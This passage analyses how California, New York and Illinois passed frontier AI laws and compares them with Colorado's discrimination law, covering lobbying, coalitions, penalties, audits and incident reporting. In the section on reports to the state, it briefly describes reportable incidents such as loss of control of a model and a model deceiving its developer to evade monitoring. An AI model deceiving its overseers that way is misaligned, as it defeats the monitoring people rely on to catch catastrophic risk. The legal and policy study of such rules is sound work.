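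Colorado's own officials made the law easier to attack. xAI quoted Governor Polis and Attorney General Weiser, both Democrats, throughout its complaint, so it could present its case as agreement with them. If the officials responsible for SB 53 had spoken about it in the same way, its opponents would presumably have quoted them too. xAI also cited the executive order to support its claim that Colorado's law hurt the national economy.

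None of this shows by itself that frontier laws were hurt. The best evidence that they were is still Polis's support for broad federal preemption. The request for delay by three Colorado Democrats in Congress is weaker evidence, because they wanted time to fix one state law and did not necessarily want Congress to block all of them. The congressional letter that named RAISE beside Colorado's law connects the two kinds of law, but its signers may have objected to RAISE even without Colorado's law.

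EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) says the law has been at the center of state and federal debate since it passed. This fairly describes the law's prominence, but criticism of a prominent law does not necessarily lead legislators to reject a different one.

The claim that Colorado made other governors cautious is plausible for discrimination bills. Virginia's governor vetoed one in 2025, after Polis had made his regrets public, although only the governor's own explanation could connect the veto to Colorado. Colorado's trouble did not stop three governors from signing frontier bills, though it may have made them ask for lighter ones. The governors of California and New York signed theirs in late 2025, when Colorado's law was already delayed and under criticism. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, about ten weeks after the Justice Department joined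 xAI's suit.

California, which has the first frontier law, will also run a consumer program much like Colorado's. IAPP notes that the state's rules on automated decisions, adopted under its privacy law, take effect on the same day as SB 26-189.

### Did frontier legislators learn from it?

A more hopeful interpretation is that Colorado showed legislators which duties companies and governors would not accept. SB 24-205, which required reasonable care, was replaced before it took effect by SB 26-189, which relies mostly on disclosure. California moved in the same direction, from SB 1047's limits on releasing models to SB 53's transparency rules.

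The resemblance doesn't show that one state learned from the other. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, almost eight months before Colorado completed its rewrite. By then Colorado's legislators had considered a transparency bill but passed only a delay, so California could have learned from Colorado's problem but not from a finished solution. California also had its own failed bill to learn from, and New York later made RAISE similar to SB 53. These events explain the shift to disclosure in frontier laws without any influence from Colorado.

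California's SB 53 could instead have influenced Colorado's rewrite. When Colorado's working group released its draft in March 2026, SB 53 had been in force for more than two months and showed that a cautious governor would sign a disclosure law. But Colorado's August 2025 transparency proposal came before Newsom signed SB 53, so SB 53 was not the original source of that idea either. Both states may simply have reached the compromise that their industries and governors would tolerate.

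The evidence would be much stronger if a sponsor such as Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, said that Colorado's experience had changed the text of a frontier bill, or if a committee analysis cited SB 24-205 as a reason to choose disclosure over a duty of care. Without such evidence, the case that legislators learned from Colorado rests on the laws moving in a similar direction, and Illinois does not fit that pattern well. Less than two months after Colorado retreated to disclosure, Illinois went further than disclosure by requiring frontier developers to undergo independent audits.

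## How California, New York and Illinois passed frontier laws

California, New York and Illinois enacted their frontier laws between September 2025 and July 2026. Legislators in all three states considered consumer AI bills in the same sessions. Chatbot bills did well, but most bills covering any business that uses software to make decisions about people failed. The sponsors of the frontier bills in California and New York gave up much of what they originally wanted. Illinois started from the resulting weaker text and added audits.

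### California: a second attempt

After vetoing SB 1047 in 2024, Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley to lead a working group on frontier models. Their June 2025 report supported transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025) quotes the report's comparison with the tobacco industry, which kept what it knew about the dangers of smoking from the public.

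The next month, Wiener amended SB 53, a bill he had introduced earlier, to include some of these recommendations, according to Phillips-Robins and Singer's *The State of State AI Law* (2025). The Senate had passed SB 53 by 37–0 before he added the main transparency rules, so the 10–0 vote in the Assembly's privacy committee is better evidence of support for them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan still chaired that committee, and she again had a bill of her own on discrimination, AB 1018, waiting in the Senate.

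Wiener then made many concessions. He cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold for the heaviest duties from $100 million to $500 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. The bill also barred California's cities and counties from adopting their own frontier rules, so its supporters accepted the argument against a patchwork of rules, at least within the state.

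He also dropped mandatory audits, which would have begun in 2030. CSIS notes that they had been added to the bill only in July. They were cut even though the governor's own expert working group had favored independent evaluation.

After these changes, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association thanked Wiener for the improvements but said they would still oppose the bill unless he amended it further. Their first complaint was that the bill focused on large companies, although a small firm such as China's DeepSeek might build a dangerous model. The working group had warned against thresholds based on company size for the same reason. Wiener had raised the revenue threshold to satisfy opponents, which gave them grounds to object that the bill missed smaller developers.

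Anthropic, which had given SB 1047 only measured support, endorsed SB 53. It told the committee that SB 53 would formalize practices that Anthropic and other leading developers already followed, and contrasted this approach with SB 1047's "prescriptive technical mandates". Anthropic still preferred a federal law.

### New York: amendments after passage

Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the RAISE Act. Bores told Transformer (*An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*) that he wrote it because AI companies had not lived up to the spirit of their 2023 safety commitments to the White House. He did not attribute the idea to any consumer law.

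The version of New York's bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. It barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. But the governor can negotiate changes to a bill after it passes, so opponents had another six months to weaken this one.

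Industry groups used the time to campaign against New York's RAISE Act. The American Innovators Network, a startup coalition backed by Andreessen Horowitz, signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 that year and spent more than $100,000 on digital advertising against RAISE and other New York bills. Its Google ads against RAISE appeared more than six million times. Two technology trade groups, the Chamber of Progress and NetChoice, asked Governor Kathy Hochul to veto the bill.

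People involved told Transformer that they expected Governor Hochul to sign the bill but feared she would weaken it. She signed it, and the final text was weaker. It dropped the ban on releasing risky models, reduced the top fine for a first violation to $1 million and adopted California's thresholds. According to Newsday, the industry-funded political group Leading the Future had opposed the original bill but accepted the modified one.

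Newsom's signing of SB 53 made a veto by Hochul less likely, according to Transformer's sources. The law also gave her a lighter text that the same companies already had to follow, which probably made it harder for Bores and Gounardes to defend stricter terms.

### Illinois: a third state follows

Illinois Senate Democrats announced SB 315 on May 13, 2026, with less than three weeks left in the session. It was one of eight bills in a package that grew partly out of nearly 11 hours of hearings, as Schweikert reports in *Senate Democrats introduce bills to regulate artificial intelligence* (2026). The Senate passed the bill 52–5 on May 21, and the House passed it unanimously. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6.

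Senator Bill Cunningham, who led work on the package, said California and New York had motivated his colleagues and that the three states together made up about 40% of the country's AI market. Industry lobbyists had encouraged this approach, according to Schweikert's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026). An OpenAI representative told senators in April that aligned laws in the three states could set a "de facto national direction of travel", as Dougherty reports in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

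Before supporting this bill, OpenAI had backed a different Illinois bill that would have let AI labs avoid liability for catastrophic harm. Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, later called its blanket support for that bill an oversight and said OpenAI had never supported the liability shield, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*.

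The main dispute was over the annual audits. Senate Republican leader John Curran complained that the bill would let his next-door neighbor serve as an auditor. Edly-Allen, the Senate sponsor, agreed to amendments that clarified who could conduct the audits, delayed them until 2028 and stated that the bill created no civil liability. Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the state's emergency-management agency and the advocacy group Secure AI had requested the changes. The American Innovators Network still objected that Illinois was breaking an understanding that all three states would initially follow one framework.

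The audits may have survived because they were fairly modest. Scott Wisor, Secure AI's policy director, pointed out that auditors would check whether a developer followed its own framework, even if that framework permitted something risky. Legislators also had new reasons for concern. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model because of the model's hacking abilities, and CSIS reports that this made even the Trump administration more worried about frontier safety. The House sponsor, Daniel Didech, alluded to Mythos at the signing and cited an AI-assisted attack on a water utility.

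### Who joined the coalitions

The September 2025 committee analysis of SB 53 has the fullest public list of supporters for any of the three laws. It names nearly 60 organizations, and the main ones fall into these groups:

| Kind of group | Registered supporters of SB 53 |
|---|---|
| AI safety | Encode and Secure AI Project (both sponsors), Future of Life Institute, Center for AI Policy, Redwood Research, AI Futures Project, The Midas Project |
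| Labor | California Federation of Labor Unions, SEIU California, an ironworkers' council |
| Economic justice | Economic Security California Action (sponsor), TechEquity Action |
| Consumer, privacy and technology accountability | Center for Digital Democracy, Center for AI and Digital Policy, Oakland Privacy, Public Interest Privacy Center, Tech Oversight California, Transparency Coalition |
| Children and families | Common Sense Media, Children's Advocacy Institute, Mothers Against Media Addiction, Parents Together Action, Design It For Us |
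| Civil and human rights | Rights4Girls |
| AI developers | Anthropic |

The coalition behind SB 53 was much broader than the one on record for SB 1047 in April 2024, which consisted mostly of safety organizations and startups. The fight over the federal moratorium, which happened between the two lists, may have brought the groups together. Timing may also explain some of the difference, because the SB 1047 list dates from early in the session and the SB 53 list from the last days, when a bill has had more time to collect endorsements.

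StateScoop's *Advocacy groups urge Newsom to sign California's AI bill* describes a letter in which consumer and digital-rights groups explained to Newsom why they supported SB 53. They argued that policymakers had failed to see the dangers of social media in time, and that young people were now exposed to the most advanced AI systems through services they already used. The groups were citing present harms to support a law about catastrophic risk. SB 53 would do little for a teenager whom a chatbot encouraged to harm herself, because harm to one person is far below the law's threshold.

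Unions had more direct reasons to support SB 53, so their support doesn't show that they shared the sponsors' view of catastrophic risk. The law protects employees who report dangers and gives labor organizations three of the 14 seats on the body planning CalCompute, a public computing cluster.

Most of the large civil-rights organizations registered no position on SB 53. Consumer Reports and the Greenlining Institute had supported the 2024 discrimination bill, but neither they nor the ACLU registered a position on SB 53, perhaps because they had other priorities. TechEquity had also supported the discrimination bill, and its affiliate registered support for SB 53. The committee warned that some groups might not have updated their positions after the last amendments.

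In New York, labor groups, startups, investors and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton supported RAISE, according to Transformer, which also cites a poll in which 84% of New Yorkers backed it. In Illinois, Secure AI and the Transparency Coalition supported SB 315 alongside OpenAI and Anthropic. The Transparency Coalition's Steve Wimmer said the law "replaces blind trust with verifiable disclosure", in a statement published by Illinois Senate Democrats at the signing. Neither Schweikert nor Dougherty reports a civil-rights group or a union taking either side, but the state's witness slips, on which anyone can register a position, would be a better record.

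If that account is right, the law with the strictest audit requirement had the narrowest coalition of advocates. Groups focused on present harms may have helped pass California's law, but in Illinois, support from two of the largest regulated companies seems to have mattered more.

### What happened to the consumer bills

The same legislators were dealing with many consumer AI bills. New York and Illinois have two-year sessions, so the table includes bills from 2025 and 2026.

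| State | Consumer bill | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | SB 7 | Notices and human review when employers use software to manage, discipline or fire workers | Passed by both houses; vetoed October 2025 |
| California | AB 1018 | Assessments, notices and appeals for automated decisions on jobs, housing, credit and similar matters | Passed by the Assembly; stalled in the Senate, September 2025 |
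| California | SB 243 | Safety rules for companion chatbots | Signed October 2025 |
| New York | Companion chatbot law | Disclosure and responses to suicidal users | Enacted in the 2025 budget |
| New York | Rent-setting software ban | Software that coordinates landlords' terms | Signed 2025 |
| New York | Broad discrimination bill | Automated decisions across many industries | Passed by the Senate in 2026 |
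| New York | Safe By Design Act | Children's online safety, with AI companions off by default for minors | Included in the 2026 budget |
| Illinois | SB 316 and SB 317 | Companion chatbots; disclosure by customer-service chatbots | Unanimous in committee; passed by the Senate, May 2026 |
| Illinois | SB 340 | Data privacy, including profiling for loans, jobs and insurance | Party-line committee vote; passed by the Senate, May 2026 |
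| Illinois | SB 343 | Rent-setting software | Party-line committee vote; passed by the Senate, May 2026 |
| Illinois | SB 318, SB 415 and SB 416 | Ticket bots; facial recognition in schools; AI grading | Cleared committee; passed by the Senate, May 2026 |

California offers the closest comparison because Newsom decided on three AI bills within about two weeks. He signed SB 53, the frontier bill, and SB 243, the chatbot bill, but vetoed SB 7, which covered employers across the economy. In his veto message, he objected that SB 7 would require notices from any business using even harmless tools. The even broader AB 1018 never reached him.

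SB 53 may have made SB 7 easier to veto, because Newsom could say he had already signed a major AI law. If so, a frontier law would have hurt a consumer bill, the reverse of 2024, when consumer bills might have made it easier for him to reject SB 1047. But his objection to SB 7's breadth is enough to explain the veto.

The Illinois committee votes are a small test of whether an unpopular consumer bill can damage a frontier bill. On May 13, Republicans voted against the privacy and rent bills but for SB 315, the frontier bill. Illinois Senate Democrats promoted all eight bills as one plan, and Illinois Senate Republicans' *AI Transparency* (2026) also describes them as one package, but each had its own number and vote. Senators could therefore oppose the consumer bills they disliked and still support the frontier bill.

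Another Illinois bill, HB 4705, instead combined frontier safety and child protection. LegiPlex's *Illinois 2025-2026 Regular Session All Bills* lists no progress on it after a referral in March. Legislators then took up similar subjects separately in SB 315 and SB 316. They may have separated the issues deliberately, but many bills stall in committee for ordinary reasons. A different companion-chatbot bill, SB 3262, also had no recorded vote by late May, according to FastDemocracy's *Companion AI Protection Act* (2026).

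The package also left out some consumer proposals. The Illinois General Assembly's *Senate AI and Social Media* shows that the same committee had bills before it that spring on AI that prescribes medication and on AI in health-care pricing. Senate leaders chose neither for the final eight bills.

### Did the frontier bills pass because they required less of fewer companies?

The bills were easier to pass because they covered few companies. AB 1018 would have affected landlords, lenders, hospitals and employers, each with its own trade association in Sacramento. SB 53 mainly affects a handful of AI developers, and one of them supported it. Chatbot bills also regulate a limited group of companies, which might explain why they pass so often.

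But SB 1047 also covered very few companies, and Newsom vetoed it. Illinois's rent bill, SB 343, was narrow too, but the committee still split by party after the state's realtors objected that it made landlords liable for software someone else had built. Covering few companies helps a bill less if those companies, or a well-organized local industry, strongly oppose it.

Reducing the requirements seems to have mattered more. CSIS notes that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contains SB 1047's shutdown requirement. Phillips-Robins and Singer write that the California, Michigan and New York bills also moved away from SB 1047's new liability for developers. California and New York cut the top fine for a first violation to a tenth of the original figure. Leading the Future dropped its opposition to RAISE only after the amendments.

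Illinois is a partial exception, because its law requires more than the other two and passed by wider margins than most consumer bills. But the audits it requires apply to few companies. Anthropic actively supported them, and OpenAI endorsed the bill. A costly requirement can still pass if the largest companies that must comply with it don't object.

Light duties do not guarantee that a bill will pass, either. Massachusetts has a frontier bill without mandatory audits, but it was still at an early stage when CSIS compared the states in mid-2026. Michigan's bill, which does require audits, was not close to approval. Illinois legislators had a ready-made text, active leadership and two other large states to join. Light duties and a small number of regulated companies would not have provided those advantages.

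### Did earlier consumer laws lead to frontier laws?

Illinois had regulated AI in hiring years before SB 315. Since 2020 it has required employers to tell applicants when AI will analyze their video interviews, and a 2024 law bars employers from using AI in ways that discriminate. California passed its privacy law in 2018, and New York enacted its chatbot rules about a month before the legislature passed RAISE. On this evidence alone, consumer laws look like a plausible first step toward frontier laws.

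Consumer AI laws do not always lead to frontier laws. Colorado, Texas and Utah all adopted well-known consumer AI laws in 2024 or 2025, but none has enacted a frontier law comparable to those in California, New York and Illinois. The Future of Privacy Forum counted 14 states with binding AI laws from 2023 through 2025, so most states that regulate companies' use of AI have not regulated frontier models. If a consumer law makes a frontier law more likely, the effect is either small or depends on other conditions.

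The timing in Illinois also gives little support to the idea that consumer laws lead to frontier laws. The 2024 hiring law took effect only in January 2026, about four months before senators announced SB 315, so they had little enforcement experience to draw on. In the remarks that Schweikert and Dougherty quote, the Illinois sponsors cite the frontier laws in California and New York and the lack of action in Congress, but not their own hiring law. Davis Wright Tremaine finds the three frontier laws substantially harmonized, which also suggests that SB 315 followed the earlier frontier laws. The influence of one frontier law on the next is much better documented than the influence of consumer laws on frontier laws.

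Party control is an obvious confounder. Democrats held the governor's office and both legislative chambers in all three states with frontier laws, while Republicans controlled Texas and Utah. White House officials also pressed legislators in Republican states to change AI bills the White House disliked. But Democrats also controlled Colorado, which has no frontier law, so party cannot be the whole explanation. The votes were not very partisan. Only five senators, all Republicans, opposed SB 315 in Illinois. The sponsor of Michigan's frontier bill, Representative Sarah Lightner, is also a Republican.

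California is home to most of the leading AI developers, which gives its legislators both a reason to act and companies to negotiate with. Illinois has no comparable cluster, but like California and New York it has a large market that developers are unlikely to leave, which may be why sponsors there emphasized market share. Utah has a smaller market, so a frontier law there would have less influence on its own, and sponsors might reasonably decide it was not worth the effort.

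Shared sponsors are another confounder. Gounardes, the Senate sponsor of RAISE, had already passed a law protecting children on social media and later sponsored the Safe By Design Act. He compared the lobbying against RAISE to the social media companies' campaign against his earlier bill. That fight may have taught him how to handle industry opposition, which would be a benefit of consumer legislation. Or he may simply like regulating technology, in which case he would have sponsored RAISE even without the earlier bill. Secure AI's involvement in both California and Illinois could also explain some of the resemblance between their frontier laws, independently of any consumer laws.

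### Connecticut's combined act

Connecticut addressed consumer AI and frontier AI in a single 2026 law, SB 5. The bill passed the state Senate 32–4 in April and had 37 sections covering hiring software, companion chatbots, AI-generated content, job training and frontier developers, according to The Framework Newsletter (2026). Governor Ned Lamont later signed it.

Connecticut's act combines the two kinds of law, but its frontier part is small. Duball and White report in *Notable AI, privacy bills hit finish line* that large developers must set up an anonymous channel for employees to report risks and regularly update company leaders on how those risks are being handled. They mention no duty to publish a safety framework or report incidents to the state, both of which are central to the other three laws. The frontier part is therefore better described as a whistleblower provision than as a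 full frontier law.

The consumer part is also lighter than its sponsor, Senator James Maroney, originally wanted. Lamont threatened to veto a broader framework that nearly passed in 2024, and the House declined to take up another bill in 2025. The final act, which Maroney called "a start", requires disclosure when software plays a prominent role in employment decisions and makes clear that existing discrimination law applies to such tools.

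Connecticut's popular sections on chatbots and job training may have helped pass a frontier provision that few legislators would have bothered to pass alone. Or the long dispute over discrimination may have delayed a whistleblower rule that could have passed sooner by itself. Legislators voted on all 37 sections together, so their votes don't show which happened. Still, three years of conflict over a consumer law did not stop the state's Democratic governor from signing a frontier provision. Illinois legislators voted on the frontier and consumer bills separately, and nothing in those votes suggests that the frontier bill needed the consumer bills.

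### The campaign against Alex Bores

Bores ran for Congress in 2026, in the Manhattan district that Jerry Nadler was leaving. His main industry opponent was Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political group that can raise and spend unlimited sums independently of candidates). Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz, Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale and OpenAI president Greg Brockman, according to Gizmodo. The group spent roughly $8 million against Bores, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*.

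Bores lost the Democratic primary on June 23 to fellow assemblymember Micah Lasher, by 39.1% to 35.0% according to AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*. Lasher had also co-sponsored RAISE, so the result doesn't clearly show that sponsoring a frontier bill is politically risky. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that he also supported a moratorium on data center construction. Another candidate, Jack Schlossberg, complained that RAISE was "watered down". Voters who wanted less AI regulation had no obvious choice among the leading candidates, and Leading the Future endorsed none of Bores's rivals.

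Pro-Bores groups with ties to Anthropic also spent $19.26 million, according to AInauten, more than twice what Leading the Future spent against him. Estimates differ, however, and the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* gives a total of roughly $20 million for all AI interest groups. Lasher had Nadler's backing and $10 million in support from a super PAC funded by Michael Bloomberg, and these could easily account for a four-point margin.

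The attacks may have helped Bores. Axios reports that his support was in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and the campaign made him nationally known. Adam Kovacevich, who heads the Chamber of Progress, told Fortune (2026) that the other side had wanted to say it "elected a vocal AI regulation champion" but had failed. He also thought it was too early to call either side's strategy a success or failure.

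The campaign is better evidence of the political consequences of sponsoring a frontier law than of voters' views. Bores faced millions of dollars in hostile advertising over a law that Leading the Future had already accepted in its final form. A legislator could therefore attract this kind of opposition without sponsoring a consumer law like Colorado's, which covers hiring software.

The campaign against Bores has not visibly discouraged other states so far. Illinois senators passed SB 315 about a month before the primary, when the campaign was already well known, and Pritzker signed it 13 days after Bores lost. But OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, so its sponsors had less reason to expect a similar campaign against them.

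## Which legal devices the frontier laws share with the discrimination laws

Consumer laws may have done little to get frontier laws passed, and drafters do not seem to have copied much from them either. The three frontier laws resemble Colorado's original discrimination law, SB 24-205, in outline. All four make companies assess risks, publish statements and report certain harms to the state, and all four rely mainly on the attorney general for enforcement. But the frontier laws share long passages with each other and almost none with Colorado's, and most of the devices that all four have in common are older than any of them.

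### The four laws side by side

The Colorado column describes *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) as signed, before legislators replaced it. Some of the Illinois details come from the version of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state Senate passed in May 2026.

| Device | Colorado SB 24-205 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | Reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination | None; "due care" appears only in the findings | As in California | None |
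| Main risk document | Deployer's risk-management policy and yearly impact assessment | Large developer's frontier AI framework, reviewed yearly | As in California | As in California, from 2028 |
| Public statement | Website summary of high-risk systems and how the company manages discrimination risk | The framework, plus a report with each new model | As in California | As in California, plus audit results |
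| Report of harm | 90 days, to the attorney general | 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services | 72 hours, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours, to the emergency-management agency and the attorney general |
| Credit for recognized standards | A legal defense for companies that follow them and fix their own violations | No defense; the framework must cover how the developer uses them | As in California | As in California |
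| Outside audit | None | None; developers disclose any use of outside evaluators | As in California | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Size threshold | Some duties waived for deployers with fewer than 50 employees | 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | As in California | As in California |
| Trade secrets | Company may withhold them | Company may redact them, but must describe the redaction | As in California | As in California |
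| Whistleblower protection | None | Ban on retaliation; anonymous internal channel | None | Similar to California's |
| Maximum penalty | $20,000 per violation | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Up to $3 million for later violations |
| Who can sue | Attorney general | Attorney general; employees over retaliation | Attorney general | Attorney general |

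The penalties are closer than they look. Colorado's $20,000 penalty, cited in the National Association of Attorneys General's *A Deep Dive into Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act*, comes from the state's consumer protection act, which counts each affected consumer separately. A case with 50 rejected applicants could therefore have cost a company $1 million. Under their frontier laws, California and New York fine only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under it.

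### What copying looks like

To distinguish borrowing from coincidence, it can help to check whether one law came after the other, whether it repeats the other's distinctive wording, and whether its drafters named the other as a source. New York and Illinois meet these tests, because both borrowed openly from California.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists the same ten topics for a frontier AI framework, in the same order, as California's SB 53. It asks developers to describe "in detail" how they "handle" these topics, whereas SB 53 asks them to describe how they "approach" them. New York also seems to have copied a cross-reference that no longer fits. A later clause cites the transparency section for the duty to send the state summaries of risks from internal use, as California's does, but New York moved that duty out of that section. MultiState's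 *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) confirms that the final act replaced much of the original text with California's.

Illinois also passes all three tests. SB 315 repeats California's definitions nearly word for word, and Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) describes it as "modeled after similar laws in California and New York". The law firm Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the same account. A June 2026 federal draft also "closely" tracks the state frontier laws, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026).

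Colorado's law is a much weaker match on wording. It comes closest to SB 53 in its definition of AI. Both laws describe a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs that can influence "physical or virtual environments". But SB 53 also uses the phrase "engineered or machine-based" and refers to levels of autonomy. Colorado's definition does neither, but both features appear in a definition from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), quoted in the National Law Review. The phrases the two laws do share match a definition that the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted in 2023. Both states were probably drawing on standard definitions.

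No drafter's statement supports a Colorado origin either. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists SB 1047, the EU AI Act and the report of Newsom's working group as the bill's inspirations. This is only moderate evidence against a Colorado origin, because Colorado officials were criticizing their law by September 2025, and a sponsor who had borrowed from it would have had little reason to say so.

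Two American laws could also look alike because their drafters both took ideas from Europe. The law firm Fox Rothschild's *The Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) compared the way Colorado's law divides responsibility between developers and deployers to the division in the EU AI Act.

SB 53 became law 16 months after SB 24-205, so it could have borrowed from the Colorado law, though timing is the least demanding test of borrowing. But Wiener introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024, and Colorado's bill followed on April 10, according to DataGuidance's *Colorado* (2024), so anything in SB 1047's original text can't have come from Colorado's bill.

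### Reasonable care

SB 24-205's central duty was to take reasonable care against discrimination, and it covered only "known or reasonably foreseeable risks". A company that met the law's other requirements, such as documentation and impact assessments, was presumed to have taken reasonable care, but the attorney general could rebut that presumption with evidence.

SB 1047 also ended up with a duty of reasonable care, and here the timing makes it possible that the duty was borrowed from Colorado. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) contained the duty when it was introduced. Wiener replaced "reasonable assurance" with reasonable care in SB 1047 in August 2024, three months after Colorado's governor signed SB 24-205.

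The reasonable care standard is still more likely to have come from tort law than from Colorado's law. It is the ordinary standard in negligence cases, and courts have applied it to manufacturers for more than a century. A lawyer who wanted a softer standard than "reasonable assurance" could have thought of it without Colorado's example.

The frontier laws do not impose a duty of care. SB 53 (in AGORA's copy) and RAISE both include a finding that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but a finding explains why a legislature acted, and neither state can fine a developer for ignoring this one. Colorado repealed its own duty of care in 2026, so the most distinctive device in its discrimination law no longer exists in any of the four states' AI laws compared here.

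### Assessments and public statements

An impact assessment serves a different purpose from a frontier AI framework, though the two sound similar. Colorado's impact assessment would have covered one system in one kind of use. An employer would have had to record why it used a hiring tool, what data went in, what discrimination risks it foresaw, what it had done about them and how it would monitor the results. It would have had to update the assessment every year and within 90 days of a major change to the tool. The attorney general could have asked to see the assessment, but the employer would not have had to publish it.

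A frontier AI framework is a developer's general policy for all its frontier models. It is closest to the risk-management policy that Colorado required of deployers, which had to set out "principles, processes, and personnel". The closest frontier equivalent of an impact assessment is the catastrophic risk assessment that a large developer conducts for each new model and summarizes in its transparency report.

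The two kinds of law also differ on who decides what is safe enough. Colorado required a company's risk-management policy to be reasonable given recognized standards and the company's size, so the attorney general could have challenged a weak policy. California lets a developer choose its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and its own safeguards, and fines the developer if it doesn't follow them.

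California's approach has a closer precedent in privacy enforcement, where the Federal Trade Commission has long treated it as deception when a company breaks its privacy policy. SB 53 and RAISE also ban "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. That language resembles securities law, which penalizes companies for misleading investors. SB 24-205 had no similar ban.

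The impact assessments in Colorado's SB 24-205 have a separate origin in privacy law. The state's 2021 privacy act already required companies to assess risky uses of personal data. SB 24-205 built directly on that act by requiring deployers to tell consumers about their existing right to opt out of certain profiling.

The two sets of laws are most alike in the public statements they require. Colorado required developers to summarize on their websites how they managed discrimination risks, and SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The laws share no wording that suggests copying, but a court might treat the two duties alike. xAI's objection to compelled disclosure is therefore its most relevant claim for the frontier laws.

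### Reports to the state

Colorado's 90-day reporting deadline was 30 times as long as New York's and Illinois's. A developer had to tell the attorney general and every deployer it knew of within 90 days after its own tests showed that a system had probably caused discrimination, or after a deployer sent it a credible report of discrimination. Deployers that discovered discrimination also had 90 days to tell the attorney general.

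The frontier laws set shorter deadlines, but fewer events trigger them than the term "critical safety incident" suggests. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Assembly committee lists the narrower definition among the concessions to SB 53's opponents. California, New York and Illinois also give developers 24 hours to alert the police or another suitable authority if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

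The 72-hour deadline came from earlier frontier bills. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* notes that the original RAISE bill already had it, so New York kept its own deadline when it adopted most of California's text. The last version of SB 1047 also set a 72-hour deadline, counted from when a developer had facts sufficient for a "reasonable belief" that an incident had occurred. RAISE and SB 315 contain nearly the same phrase. Outside AI, European privacy law already gave companies 72 hours to report many data breaches, and New York's financial regulator gave banks and insurers the same time to report serious cybersecurity incidents.

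### Standards, size and secrecy

Colorado gave companies a strong reason to follow recognized standards. A company accused of a violation had a defense if it had found and fixed the problem itself, through user feedback, adversarial testing or an internal review, and also complied with NIST's risk-management framework and an international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, or with an equivalent. The frontier laws have no such defense. They require a large developer to explain how it incorporates standards into its framework, but following those standards does not protect it from a fine.

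The frontier laws instead offer a way to avoid duplicate reporting. California and New York can let a developer satisfy their incident-reporting rules by following a federal rule that is "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's. Illinois applies the idea to the whole act, but only if the federal rule also requires independent audits. Colorado used a similar phrase, "substantially equivalent to or more stringent than", to exempt companies that fall under comparable federal standards. The wording is close, but lawyers routinely use such phrases, so the similarity is weak evidence of borrowing.

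Both kinds of law use size thresholds, in different ways. Colorado's law covered nearly everyone that used AI in important decisions, but exempted small deployers from the paperwork if they did not train the tool on their own data and used it as the developer intended. Those deployers still owed reasonable care. The frontier laws use a computing threshold that excludes almost everyone from the start. CSIS traces that threshold to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which came out months before Colorado's bill.

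All four laws protect trade secrets. In Colorado, a deployer that withheld information had to tell the consumer and give a reason. A frontier developer that removes information from a published document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reasons for removing it allow. It must also keep the full version for five years. It can also redact information to protect cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Many disclosure laws have trade-secret exceptions, so this resemblance needs no special explanation.

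### Audits, whistleblowers and lawsuits

Illinois did not take its audit rules from Colorado. Colorado's SB 24-205 let a deployer hire someone else to complete its impact assessment, but did not require this or say that the person hired had to be independent. Under Illinois's SB 315, the auditor and the developer can have no financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and examines the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days.

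CSIS reports that the first version of RAISE required audits, as did SB 1047 and an earlier version of SB 53, but that fierce opposition led to their removal from RAISE. Illinois legislators were reviving a requirement that legislators in California and New York had already drafted.

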